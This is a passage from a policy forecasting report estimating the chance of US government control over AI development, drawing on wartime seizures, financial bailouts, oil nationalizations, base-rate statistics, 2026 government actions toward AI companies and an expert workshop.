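There are also wartime precedents for how the government might respond if a company refused a defense demand. In 1918 the War Department seized the gunmaker Smith & Wesson, which was in conflict with a federal labor board, and took over nearly all its operating decisions. In 1942 President Roosevelt did the same to S.A. Woods, an arms manufacturer that rejected a labor board's order. Hanna's list of seizures in the Second World War has more than 60 entries, one of which covers 3,300 coal mines. But many of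 these takeovers changed very little. When Roosevelt seized the railroads in late 1943, he made their presidents colonels and left them in charge, raised wages, and returned the companies after 19 days. If the government treated an AI company this way, it would hardly count as state control, because the same people would still decide what to train.

Like most of those wartime seizures, the 1952 seizure of the steel mills was meant to prevent a strike. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), steelworkers had called a national strike for April 9, and President Truman believed a stoppage would immediately endanger national defense. He ordered the seizure on April 8 and lost in court on June 2. Two of the six justices in the majority held that only Congress could authorize a seizure, while the other four thought a president might be able to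 act alone in a different emergency. The takeovers of the railroads in 1917 and of airport screening in 2001 both rested on laws that Congress had passed, which suggests that forecasters should watch Congress closely. A forecasting question also needs a minimum duration, because otherwise the eight weeks of control before Truman's defeat in court would count as a takeover.

After the September 11 attacks, the US government took over airport screening but not the airlines. Congress replaced private screeners with a federal agency, which recruited about 60,000 people in its first year. The airlines received $5 billion in direct aid and access to as much as $10 billion in loans and guarantees, and the government mostly stayed out of their decisions. The screening companies had failed at the task that now worried the public, whereas the airlines mainly needed money. An AI company whose model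 helped attackers would be more like the screening companies.

How often the 2008 crisis led to government control depends on what counts as a case. The crisis as a whole led to a takeover, but fewer than 1 percent of the rescued companies came under government control. Neither figure suits trigger E, the financial failure of a leading AI company, because most of the 707 rescued banks weren't about to collapse.

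A better class for trigger E is large companies in danger of failing. Five of nine well-known cases ended in government control: the railroad Penn Central in the 1970s, the bank Continental Illinois in 1984, and AIG, General Motors and the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac (counted together) in 2008 and 2009. The government helped Lockheed in 1971, Chrysler in 1980 and Citigroup in 2008 without taking full control, and it let Lehman Brothers fail. If we add Pan Am, Enron and WorldCom, which also went bankrupt without a takeover, the rate falls to five of twelve, or 42 percent.

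The illustrative table gives trigger E a response probability of 15 percent. Using 40 percent would raise the combined probability from 15.7 to 18.9 percent. The 15 percent figure is still defensible, because a wealthy technology company might buy a failing AI lab before the government had to. Governments that rescue companies also tend to leave technical decisions alone. The Obama administration forced out General Motors' chief executive and controlled its restructuring, but did not want to make decisions about car design.

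### How missing cases inflate the estimate

Hanna openly sympathizes with public ownership and uses the history to argue that a takeover of the fossil fuel industry is realistic. Collecting takeovers makes sense for that purpose, but estimating how often they happen also requires counting the shocks that didn't lead to one. The table above has four takeovers in 11 rows, or 36 percent, but someone who saw only those four rows would conclude that the government always takes control.

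The size of the error depends on how many quiet cases are missing. Suppose a record contains every takeover but only a fraction q of the shocks that ended without one. If the true response probability is r, the record will show

r / [r + q(1 − r)]

If the true probability of a government takeover after an event is 5 percent, and the historical record includes every takeover but only one in ten of the events that led to none, the apparent probability is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.095), or 34 percent. If the record includes half of the events that led to no takeover, the apparent probability is still 9.5 percent, almost twice the true value.

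The table's seven cases in which the government did not take control are only the famous ones, so 36 percent is also too high. Refinery explosions, blackouts and data breaches happen regularly, and when the government doesn't take control afterward, almost nobody remembers. A forecaster should choose a rule for which shocks to include, perhaps every accident or attack that cost more than a billion dollars, before checking how the government responded.

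Such a rule is especially important for trigger B, a serious attack or accident that AI made possible. If September 11 counts once, the table contains five attacks and accidents, one of which led to a takeover. The illustrative response probability is 8 percent, or about one in twelve. Both figures could be right, because a rule that admits smaller disasters will add many more cases that led to no takeover. The historical cases should match the severity of the event the forecaster has in mind.

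### When disasters change policy

Political scientists call a sudden disaster that draws attention to a policy failure a "focusing event". In *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland studies aviation security, the September 11 attacks, earthquakes and hurricanes to find out when such events lead to change. The conditions include media attention, an issue that matters to much of the public, advocacy groups that care about it, and existing policy ideas. How much governments learn also depends on the type of disaster and the interest groups involved.

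Airport screening met these conditions unusually well. The bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988 and the loss of TWA Flight 800 in 1996 had already prompted debates about aviation security, so officials had proposals ready in 2001, when the government responded faster than it had before. A forecaster can therefore check, before any AI disaster happens, whether detailed plans for a takeover exist and who supports them. Proposals for a national AGI project and for turning AI companies into public agencies are already circulating, but supporters of stricter testing and licensing also have plans ready.

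Birkland distinguishes new laws and regulations from changes in how people understand a problem and from shifts in political alliances. State control would be an extreme form of new law or regulation, so we can't infer much about takeovers just from evidence that disasters often change policy. All five attacks and accidents in the table led to new rules, but only one led to government control. It helps to estimate the chance of major legislation separately from the chance that such legislation imposes state control. If half of serious AI disasters produced major legislation, and one in six of those laws put the government in charge of AI development, the response probability would be 0.5 × 1/6, or about 8 percent.

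A slow crisis may not have the same effect. The COVID-19 pandemic lacked several features of a typical focusing event, since experts had expected something like it and it struck everywhere at once. A gradual rise in AI-enabled fraud might create less pressure for a government takeover than one spectacular attack, even if the fraud caused more total damage.

### What oil nationalizations add

The US government has rarely taken over a major industry in peacetime, but oil-producing countries have nationalized oil companies often enough for researchers to model it statistically. Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011), in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, found that governments are more likely to nationalize when oil prices are high and political institutions are weak. In a summary of an earlier version for the economics site VoxEU, they counted 73 nationalizations of foreign-owned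 oil companies from 1960 to 2002, most of them in the 1970s, when prices were very high. Individual countries also became more likely to expropriate when checks on their governments weakened.

Their explanation is that a government can't fully bind itself. It could promise to raise taxes when oil prices rise and otherwise leave the company alone, but it also enforces the contract, so only its interest in future revenue protects the company. Private companies usually run oil fields more efficiently, which gives the government a reason to put off seizing them. When the oil price is high enough, the immediate gain from a seizure outweighs the later loss.

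The same reasoning could make a takeover of AI companies more or less likely. A government that expects private labs to build much better models next year has a reason to leave them alone, but it loses that reason if officials think the decisive model already exists.

Mahdavi (2014), in *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?*, puts numbers on the yearly risk. The study covers 62 oil-producing countries from 1945 to 2005 and counts a nationalization when a government sets up an oil company in which it owns the majority. These are the modeled chances that a country nationalizes in a given year:

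| Change in conditions | Chance before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|
| Oil price rises from average to far above average (three standard deviations) | about 1% | about 4% |
| Country joins OPEC, the oil exporters' group | about 1% | just under 5% |
| Country moves from full autocracy to full democracy | about 3% | under 1% |

Over three years, a 1 percent yearly chance of nationalization adds up to 3 percent, and a 4 percent yearly chance adds up to 11.5 percent. Mahdavi counts 45 nationalizations since the 1930s in a sample of about 60 countries. People can therefore use the same record to argue that nationalization is rare or that most oil producers eventually do it.

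Nationalizations also came in waves. Each one made others more likely over the next few years, probably because it reduced the risk of retaliation by foreign governments. If China took direct control of its AI labs, an American takeover might also become more likely, but for a different reason. American AI companies are domestic, so Washington already has little retaliation to fear.

The models work better for comparing conditions than for predicting what a particular country will do. The modeled chance for the United States peaked at 10 percent in 1974, after the Arab oil embargo, but the country never nationalized its oil industry. Uganda had a modeled chance of only 0.28 percent in 2012, when it approved a national oil company, though that company had almost no role in production. A forecaster could reasonably use the finding that a much more valuable industry faces several times the usual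 risk, but should be wary of applying the 1 percent figure to AI. Most oil nationalizations took property from foreigners, who couldn't vote, and oil fields, unlike AI researchers, can't leave for a competitor.

The rate of government takeovers can also change sharply over time. According to an article in FREE Policy Briefs, expropriating oil companies wasn't feasible at first because their home countries posed a credible military threat, and it became much more common once that threat faded. Mexico in 1938 and Iran in 1951 had gone ahead anyway and faced embargoes. A forecast for the 1970s based on the few expropriations of the 1950s would have been far too low. Takeovers of AI development could similarly become more likely if officials come to see AI as decisive for military power.

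### Estimating a rate from few cases or none

When a record contains no takeovers, dividing the number of takeovers by the number of cases gives zero, which is almost never a sensible forecast. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way around this. Suppose a forecaster starts by treating every possible rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally plausible. After seeing k takeovers in n cases, the average of the rates, weighted by how plausible each one now is, is

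(k + 1) / (n + 2)

This is the same as adding one imaginary takeover and one imaginary quiet case to the record. The British statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a different starting point that gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100 percent. It amounts to adding half a case of each kind:

(k + 0.5) / (n + 1)

None of the 35 innovations was a private project that the government nationalized midway. Laplace's rule therefore puts the rate of such takeovers at 1/37, or 2.7 percent, and Jeffreys's rule puts it at 0.5/36, or 1.4 percent. Even if the true rate were 8.2 percent, a set of 35 would have a one-in-twenty chance of including no such case. A high rate is unlikely, but 35 cases are too few to distinguish a rate of 1 percent from one of 5 percent.

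The rules are less helpful when the cases are years, because the forecaster has to choose when the record begins. The United States had no takeover of AI development in the four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It also had none in the 70 years after the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of at least one takeover in the next m years after n quiet years is m / (n + m + 1). For a period of three years, the results are:

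| Start of the record | Quiet years | Laplace's rule | Jeffreys's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of ChatGPT, 2022 | 4 | 37.5% | 23% |
| Dartmouth workshop, 1956 | 70 | 4.1% | 2.1% |

Neither row is a good forecast. The short record gives a high number mainly because four years are too few to outweigh the assumption that any rate is possible. The long record gives a low number because it includes decades when AI companies barely existed, so governments had nothing worth taking over. The unit of time also matters, since counting 48 quiet months instead of four quiet years raises the Laplace estimate from 37.5 to 42 percent.

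A better approach is to base the starting estimate on evidence from related cases instead of assuming no prior knowledge. Mahdavi did this for oil by combining expert interviews with earlier research. For AI, a forecaster might start from a rate of 1 percent a year and weight it as if half a takeover had been observed in 50 years. Four years without a takeover would then lower the estimate only to 0.5/54, or 0.93 percent a year. The result depends heavily on the choice of 1 percent, but other people can see that choice and dispute it.

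### How much the reference class changes the answer

For trigger C, the estimate depends on which wars we count. The government took over private industries in both world wars and the Korean War, but not during the wars in Vietnam, the Persian Gulf in 1991, Afghanistan or Iraq. The last column shows what the combined probability in the illustrative table would be if Laplace's figure replaced the 35 percent response probability for war and everything else stayed the same.

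| Reference class | Wars with takeovers | Laplace's rule | Jeffreys's rule | Combined probability (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World wars and Korea | 3 of 3 | 80% | 88% | 18.8% |
| All seven wars | 3 of 7 | 44% | 44% | 16.3% |
| The four wars after Korea | 0 of 4 | 17% | 10% | 14.4% |

The choice between Laplace and Jeffreys matters much less here than which wars are counted. A long war with China over Taiwan would strain American industry more than the Gulf War did, so the older cases deserve considerable weight if trigger C means that kind of war. But the later wars show how the government behaves when it can rely on large defense contractors. Hanna also notes that unions largely supported the Vietnam War, and that their support removed the labor disputes behind many earlier seizures. Adding smaller operations such as Grenada, Panama, Kosovo and Libya would bring the record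 to 3 of 11 and Laplace's figure to 31 percent.

In all these frequencies, a war counts as a success if the government took over any industry. Wilson's government took over railroads, telegraphs, telephones and radio but left most manufacturers with their owners. If a major war had an 80 percent chance of leading to some takeover, and AI companies then had a one-in-three chance of being among those taken over, the response probability for AI would be about 27 percent.

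## What US actions toward AI companies in 2025 and 2026 show

Cases involving railroads, banks and oil companies are only indirect evidence about AI. In 2026 the US government responded to several events in the AI industry, and forecasters can use each response as evidence of how it reacts to possible triggers. Most of the responses fell well short of state control. The government's informal approval of new models came closer, and people disagree about whether it already counts as state control.

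President Trump began by loosening control. His administration repealed Biden's reporting requirements in January 2025 and rescinded a Biden-era rule on exporting chips and model weights in May. The law firm Paul, Weiss describes a "totally hands-off approach" to federal regulation that lasted more than a year. A forecaster extrapolating from that period would have expected very little of what followed.

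| Dates in 2026 | Trigger | Legal power | Government's action | What it came to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 24–27 | Anthropic's refusal to lift limits on military use | Defense Production Act, threatened only | Demanded unrestricted use by a deadline | Nothing |
| From February 27 | The same refusal | Two laws on supply-chain risk | Excluded Anthropic from defense work | Who supplies the military |
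| June 2 | Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April | Executive order | Set up voluntary early access | Nothing directly, but officials may see models first |
| June | No clear trigger | None | Trump's remarks on equity stakes | Nothing |
| June 12 – July 1 | A reported way around Fable 5's safeguards | Export controls | Barred foreign nationals from two models | Release of two finished models, for 19 days |
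| June 26 – July 8 | OpenAI's plan to release GPT-5.6 | None, only a request | Asked for a limited launch | Timing of one release |
| September 29 | No single event | Voluntary accord | Obtained safety commitments | Some internal safety arrangements |
| Summer to December | Advances in code-breaking | None, only a reported request | Reportedly asked companies to pause research | Perhaps one field of research |

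### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the only episode that clearly matches a trigger on the illustrative list (D, a company's refusal of a defense demand). In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that, within 180 days, the Pentagon's AI contracts permit "any lawful use." Anthropic's contract ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that officials threatened both to invoke the Defense Production Act and to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

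How close this came to state control depends on what the Pentagon wanted. Rozenshtein distinguishes two possible demands. The Pentagon might have wanted Anthropic's model, Claude, without the contract's restrictions, which would have changed the terms of one sale. Or it might have wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without its built-in safety limits, which would have put the government in charge of part of a company's training. Rozenshtein thought the first more likely.

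Anthropic did not give in. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reported that on February 27 Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing business with it. Formal letters followed on March 3. Quartz (2026) notes that the Pentagon had never applied the "supply chain risk" label to an American company, and that Congress wrote the two laws behind it to guard against foreign adversaries.

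Courts have ruled differently on the two designations. In August federal judge Rita Lin ruled against one. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) quotes her finding that the government had imposed "sweeping penalties" mainly because Anthropic criticized its views. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions could make it unreliable in military operations. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant one because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three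 major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon could drop its threat of compulsion because other companies were willing to supply it. Several had already accepted its terms for unclassified work, and xAI had done so for classified work. This is good evidence that the response probability is low when suppliers compete, but much weaker evidence about a future in which only one company has a model that the armed forces badly want.

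The designation also made it harder to justify using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic, because the president would have to call a product essential to national defense after the Pentagon had called it a risk.

### How early access became something like a veto

In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking, a kind of trigger that the illustrative table leaves to the residual path. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the June 2 executive order as largely a response to this. The order directed the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles codes and electronic spying, to develop a classified benchmark to decide which models the order covers. Developers of those models could then give officials access up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create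 any "mandatory governmental licensing" of AI models.

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered the company to keep both models from foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew the models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the order the first use of export controls on access to an AI model.

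The order came after researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the government had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and issued the order only after the company refused. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass exposed only routine abilities, and that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. If Anthropic is right, the government acted on a fairly minor incident, and a serious AI-enabled attack could bring a much stronger response.

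The legal basis for the order was questionable. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can legally count as exporting it. But Fable 5's users receive only answers, not the model's weights or code, so it is doubtful that they have been given the technology. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to this kind of remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover it.

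Anthropic cooperated instead of challenging the order in court, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Another company sued on June 23, a week before the government lifted the controls. As with Intel's shares, the government's legal theory was doubtful, but the company's consent kept that from being an obstacle.

The government also influenced the product. Anthropic worked with officials on a new filter, which blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power to help test them. None of this let officials decide what Anthropic would train next. The order's ban on foreign employees came closest, because it could have kept some of the company's researchers from working with the models.

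On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called this "bad news". By July 8 the administration had cleared a broad launch. The government issued no order this time, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor that, by the government's account, had refused a request.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says these steps amount to a licensing system in which the president decides what standards models must meet and when companies may release them. Some on the right agree with this description. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the voluntary program a de facto licensing regime, which its author had predicted when Trump signed the order.

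The administration reportedly completed its framework for the program in early August but kept it secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October analysis in Lawfare, lists what outsiders still didn't know, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it and whether companies may share their models with foreign governments. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

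### Equity stakes, voluntary commitments and a disputed request

In June Trump also spoke publicly about the government taking equity stakes in AI companies. His remarks have no legal force, and even an actual stake, like the one in Intel, doesn't necessarily give the government control. The remarks are most relevant to trigger E, because a president who already favors government ownership of shares may ask for them sooner when a company needs rescuing.

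The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on September 29, is a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Outside auditors can tell the government a lot about a company, but the accord is closer to a reporting duty than to control unless a bad audit can stop a training run.

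The cryptography episode is different because it concerns research rather than release. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were advancing unexpectedly fast on mathematics that could help break encryption. It also reports that the administration asked them to pause this work, partly for fear that China might steal it, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. OpenAI and Anthropic published a joint statement on December 5 that described weaknesses they had found in some encryption but announced no pause. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA has since disputed the reports of a request.

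If the request was real, it went further into AI development than any other action in the table, because officials were trying to influence what companies study. But it was also among the weakest measures, because a company could apparently refuse. It is unknown what would happen to a company that did.

### What near misses do to an estimate

The simplest way to learn from these episodes is to count them. Five began with something like a trigger: Anthropic's refusal, the Mythos announcement, the Fable 5 bypass, the planned release of GPT-5.6 and the advances in code-breaking. None of the five led to a takeover.

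A forecaster who is unsure of a response probability can describe it with a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), which spreads belief over every rate from 0 to 100 percent. The two numbers act like imaginary past cases: a triggers that led to a takeover and b that didn't. Laplace's rule is the special case that starts from Beta(1, 1). After k takeovers in n real triggers, the average becomes

(a + k) / (a + b + n)

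Suppose, for illustration, that the forecaster starts with Beta(1, 9), which has an average of 10 percent. After five triggers without a takeover, the distribution becomes Beta(1, 14), with an average of 1/15, or 6.7 percent, a one-third drop. Cutting all five response probabilities in the illustrative trigger table by a third would lower the combined probability from 15.7 to 11.6 percent.

The estimate drops less if the forecaster held it more firmly at the start. Beta(10, 90) also has an average of 10 percent but represents 100 imaginary cases instead of ten, so five real cases lower the average only to 9.5 percent. Beta(0.2, 1.8) has the same starting average but represents only two imaginary cases, so the five real cases lower it to 2.9 percent.

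A count also treats every outcome short of a takeover as the same, whether officials ignored the trigger or forced a model off the market. A forecaster can use that difference by considering two kinds of government. A "ready" government takes control after 20 percent of triggers, takes forceful but limited action after 40 percent and does little after the other 40 percent. A "reluctant" one takes control after 5 percent, takes limited action after 10 percent and does little after 85 percent. If the forecaster gives the government a one-in-three chance of being ready, the response probability starts at 10 percent. One trigger then changes that probability as follows.

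| What the forecaster learns (illustrative figures) | Chance that the government is ready | Response probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 33% | 10.0% |
| Only that no takeover followed | 30% | 9.4% |
| The government did little | 19% | 7.9% |
| The government took forceful but limited action | 67% | 15.0% |

In this example, a near miss raises the estimate by half, even though a simple count would lower it. This result depends on the assumption that ready governments take limited action more often than reluctant ones. Reluctant governments might instead take limited action after 40 percent of triggers, because it lets them avoid a takeover, and ready ones after only 10 percent, because they prefer to wait for a chance to go further. The same near miss would then lower the response probability to 6.7 percent. Whether the events of 2026 should raise or lower the estimate depends on which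 assumption is closer to the truth.

### Why counting five quiet triggers may mislead

The episodes varied widely, and none was a severe test. Nobody had used AI to black out a city, no rival had pulled ahead and no leading company had collapsed. Strictly counted, the record contains one case of trigger D and none of A, B, C or E. If the 6 percent response probability for D is treated as resting on ten imaginary cases, adding one real case without that response lowers it to about 5.5 percent. The combined probability in the illustrative table then drops only from 15.7 to 15.5 percent.

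The five actions also weren't independent. The same administration handled all of them within a year, and four involved Anthropic. If they count as only two separate observations, the estimate from a Beta(1, 9) prior falls to 8.3 percent rather than 6.7. Some of the actions are unfinished. The Pentagon's case is still in court, and a takeover could come later, as when the government took over the railroads months after the country entered the First World War.

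The recent AI record may leave out interventions because they were kept secret, whereas the history of nationalization tends to leave out shocks that led to nothing. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without telling the public. Outsiders don't know how long those decisions lasted or whether the companies objected, so they can't say how many near misses there have been.

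Precedents may make the next intervention easier. The government now has a classified benchmark, a channel for asking companies to delay a model, and experience using export controls to get one withdrawn. Tech Policy Press considers this use of export controls the real novelty, because officials applied rules written for discrete transfers of goods or code to a service that anyone can reach at any time. The September court ruling could also help a future administration. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, argues that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk.

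A rising response probability can hide behind a quiet record. Suppose it starts at 5 percent and each intervention raises it by 3 points. The chance of getting through five triggers without a takeover is

0.95 × 0.92 × 0.89 × 0.86 × 0.83 = 56%

By then the response probability has reached 20 percent, but the forecaster using Beta(1, 9) has lowered the estimate to 6.7 percent. Precedents can also lower the response probability. Judge Lin's ruling makes it riskier for officials to punish a company that criticizes them, and the risk will grow if the full appeals court reverses the September decision.

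The softer measures might also explain why no takeover followed. If officials can delay a model with a phone call, they have little reason to take over the company that made it. The response probability would then be low while companies keep agreeing, but could jump if one refused at a bad moment. Companies mostly cooperated in the five episodes, so only the two in which the government treated Anthropic quite harshly give evidence of how it would treat a company that didn't.

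### Does a forced withdrawal count as state control?

A temporary block on one model does not count as state control under this report's definition, but someone could reasonably use a lower threshold, which would raise the count a good deal.

| What counts as a takeover (illustrative update from Beta(1, 9)) | Takeovers in five triggers | Updated response probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting control over what companies train and release | 0 | 6.7% |
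| Also the forced withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 1 | 13.3% |
| Also the limited launch of GPT-5.6 | 2 | 20.0% |

Reclassifying the June 12 order alone doubles the estimate. If the forecaster scaled all five response probabilities in the illustrative table to match, the combined probability would be 19.6 percent instead of 11.6. But the second row's figure doesn't belong in a table built for the first, because it is an estimate of how often the US government forces a model off the market, which is a different and more common event. The starting figure of 10 percent would probably have been higher if the forecaster had had that event in mind from the start. And if one withdrawal is enough to count as state control, then state control has already happened, and the forecaster can only estimate whether it will happen again.

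De facto licensing is harder to classify. The Center for American Progress describes something very close to a standing rule on releases, which would count. But it may not count, because the June order states that it imposes no requirement, no company is publicly known to have had a model blocked for more than a few weeks, and companies still choose what to train. On the public evidence, the government influences releases but has no standing veto over them. This conclusion is less secure because the rules are secret and VandeHei reports that several models were rejected.

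A forecaster can give this doubt a number. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that an impartial judge who read the framework and the government's letters to companies would say that state control already exists. If it doesn't, the chance that it will by the end of 2029 is the illustrative 15.7 percent. The total is then

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.157 = 32.6%

Doubt about whether the government's current actions already count as state control more than doubles the estimate. Doubling any single number in the illustrative table would raise it by less. A forecasting question can avoid most of this doubt by naming an observable test, such as whether the government blocks the release of a leading model for at least six months or forbids a company to begin a training run.

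### Steps toward control or substitutes for it

People who see these acts as steps toward state control point to how quickly the acts became stronger. In 2025 the administration opposed licensing. By the end of June 2026 it had withdrawn two models and delayed a third, and by December it was reportedly asking companies to stop a line of research. Reddy notes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the government used the voluntary system within weeks to shape the release of two of the most powerful models. Each intervention also gives officials more information, staff and confidence for the next. Soft nationalization would look like this while it was happening, and there may never be a single event that marks the change to state control.

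AI companies may help bring about a licensing law. Days before the June 12 letter, Amodei wrote that the government should have the power to block models that outside assessments found unacceptably risky, with protection against arbitrary decisions. When the government lifted the export controls, Anthropic called for binding rules for the whole industry. A licensing law supported by the companies it covers would face far less resistance than a seizure.

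On the opposing reading, the government keeps intervening only as much as it needs to. It had a dangerous model fixed and released again, replaced a supplier that refused its terms, and obtained safety commitments without passing a law. In each case, a takeover would have required much more of the government and added little. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* describes the June order as a continuation of how this administration already governs, with wide presidential discretion and little ordinary rulemaking. If the administration can get its way through discretion, it has no obvious need to run a laboratory.

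The government also has economic reasons for restraint. War on the Rocks warns that unpredictable interruptions to American models drive users toward cheaper Chinese ones that are almost as good. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement in June because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry.

If these acts are steps toward state control, later interventions should last longer, cover more companies and extend from model releases to training and research. If they are substitutes for it, interventions should stay short and end in agreements. The evidence so far is mixed. The restriction on Anthropic's models lasted 19 days and the one on GPT-5.6 about 12, and both companies then resumed selling their models. But within months the government went from intervening with one company to intervening with several, and the cryptography request, if it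 happened, concerned research.

Congress could set some of the rules for government intervention in AI. The Center for American Progress wants a law that lets the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends that Congress define each agency's role and put the Commerce Department's AI testing center in charge of evaluations. Laws like these would make short interventions more common and lasting ones harder to impose. A law that required a license for every large training run would itself count as state control.

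Each reading can be right about a different kind of control. Requests and export controls probably substitute for owning AI companies, since they give officials much of what ownership would, but they may still be steps toward controlling what the companies release. A forecaster who accepts both readings would lower the response probabilities for some triggers in the illustrative table and raise the probability of the residual path, which includes gradual change. For example, halving the response probabilities for an AI-enabled disaster and a defense refusal while raising the residual path from 3 to 8 percent would increase the combined probability from 15.7 to 18.0 percent and make the residual path the largest in the table.

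## What expert workshops and panels forecast

The events of 2026 can be interpreted in more than one way, so estimating the chance of state control still depends partly on judgment. Some researchers have collected judgments from groups of policy experts and experienced forecasters. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, came closest to a direct forecast of state control in a three-hour online workshop it ran in 2025.

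### A 34 percent chance of a government-led project

According to *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, the organizers listed 82 candidates, invited 26 and ended up with 11 participants. Six were professional forecasters and five were experts on US AI policy. The experts' past employers included the Defense Department, the CIA, an Energy Department laboratory and two AI companies.

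The organizers asked forecasters and policy experts how likely it is that a government-led project would build and acquire the first AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold, assuming that someone in the United States develops it by the end of 2035. The average answer was 34 percent. The forecasters averaged 28 percent and the policy experts 40 percent, so the overall average depends partly on how many of each took part. A group of ten experts and one forecaster with the same views would have averaged 39 percent.

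"Tenfold" refers to research on algorithms and new model designs. In principle, a trial could test for it. Some research teams would work for ten weeks without recent AI, and others would work for one week with the new system. Judges would then compare the results without knowing which teams had used the new system.

As in the 35-innovation dataset, "government-led" means that the government both controls development and acquires the finished model. A government that only had the power to halt every training run would not count. Neither would one that took over a system after a company had finished it, which three participants thought more likely than a government-led project. In these respects, 34 percent is too low as an estimate of state control.

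The condition in the question, by contrast, lowers the estimate. The 34 percent applies only if an American developer builds such a system by 2035. If the chance of that is 80 percent, the chance that it happens and the government leads the project is 0.80 × 0.34, or 27 percent. For a deadline at the end of 2029, a forecaster might put the chance of the system at 40 percent, which gives 13.6 percent. Even that is probably too high, because four participants thought the government would be too slow to organize a project if the system arrived within a few years. The 13.6 percent is close to the 15.7 percent from the illustrative trigger table only by coincidence, since the table's figures are invented and its question is different.

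On average, the participants' 90 percent intervals ran from 11 to 61 percent. Each participant's interval was an estimate of where a perfectly rational forecaster with all the available information would place the probability. The intervals therefore describe how far better information might move a participant's forecast, not how much the participants disagreed with one another.

### Why the five forms add up and triggers don't

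The participants also divided the 34 percent among five forms that a government-led project could take. The numbers in brackets show how many participants gave each argument.

| Form | What it covers | Forecast | An argument for | An argument against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium | The government coordinates two or more labs | 14% | The government avoids choosing one winner (4) | Rival companies may work badly together (2) |
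| Private contractor | One company agrees to build the system under contract | 9% | Companies already want to build it and would gain funding (2) | The government won't want to choose one winner (2) |
| Government lab | One government lab runs the project from start to finish | 4% | The government could ban private AGI research and hire the staff (1) | Government labs are far behind in talent and computing power (4) |
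| Nationalization | The project starts in a private lab and ends in a government one | 4% | A sudden disaster could call for fast action (1) | The public and lobbyists would probably oppose it (3) |
| Legal compulsion | The government forces one company to build the system | 3% | A rival's military advance could call for a quick reaction (5) | The political climate doesn't support it (3) |

These five probabilities add up to 34 percent without double counting, because only one project can be the first to build the system and the definitions give every project exactly one form. For example, any project with two or more labs is a consortium, even if the government has nationalized one of them. Adding the probabilities of triggers could double count, because a war and a rival's breakthrough can both happen, and each can be enough to bring about the same consortium.

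A trigger is a reason for the government to act, and a form is how it acts, so any trigger could lead to any form. Adding the workshop's 4 percent for nationalization to a table of triggers would therefore count a nationalization prompted by a disaster twice.

For seven of the 11 participants, the probabilities of the five forms added up exactly to their overall forecast. Three were off by one percentage point and one by eight. These totals matched far better than those in Koehler's experiment on college majors, where most people's totals were much too high. But the workshop participants gave both the total and its parts, so they could adjust one to fit the other. The match shows that they understood the question, but it is little evidence that 34 percent is right.

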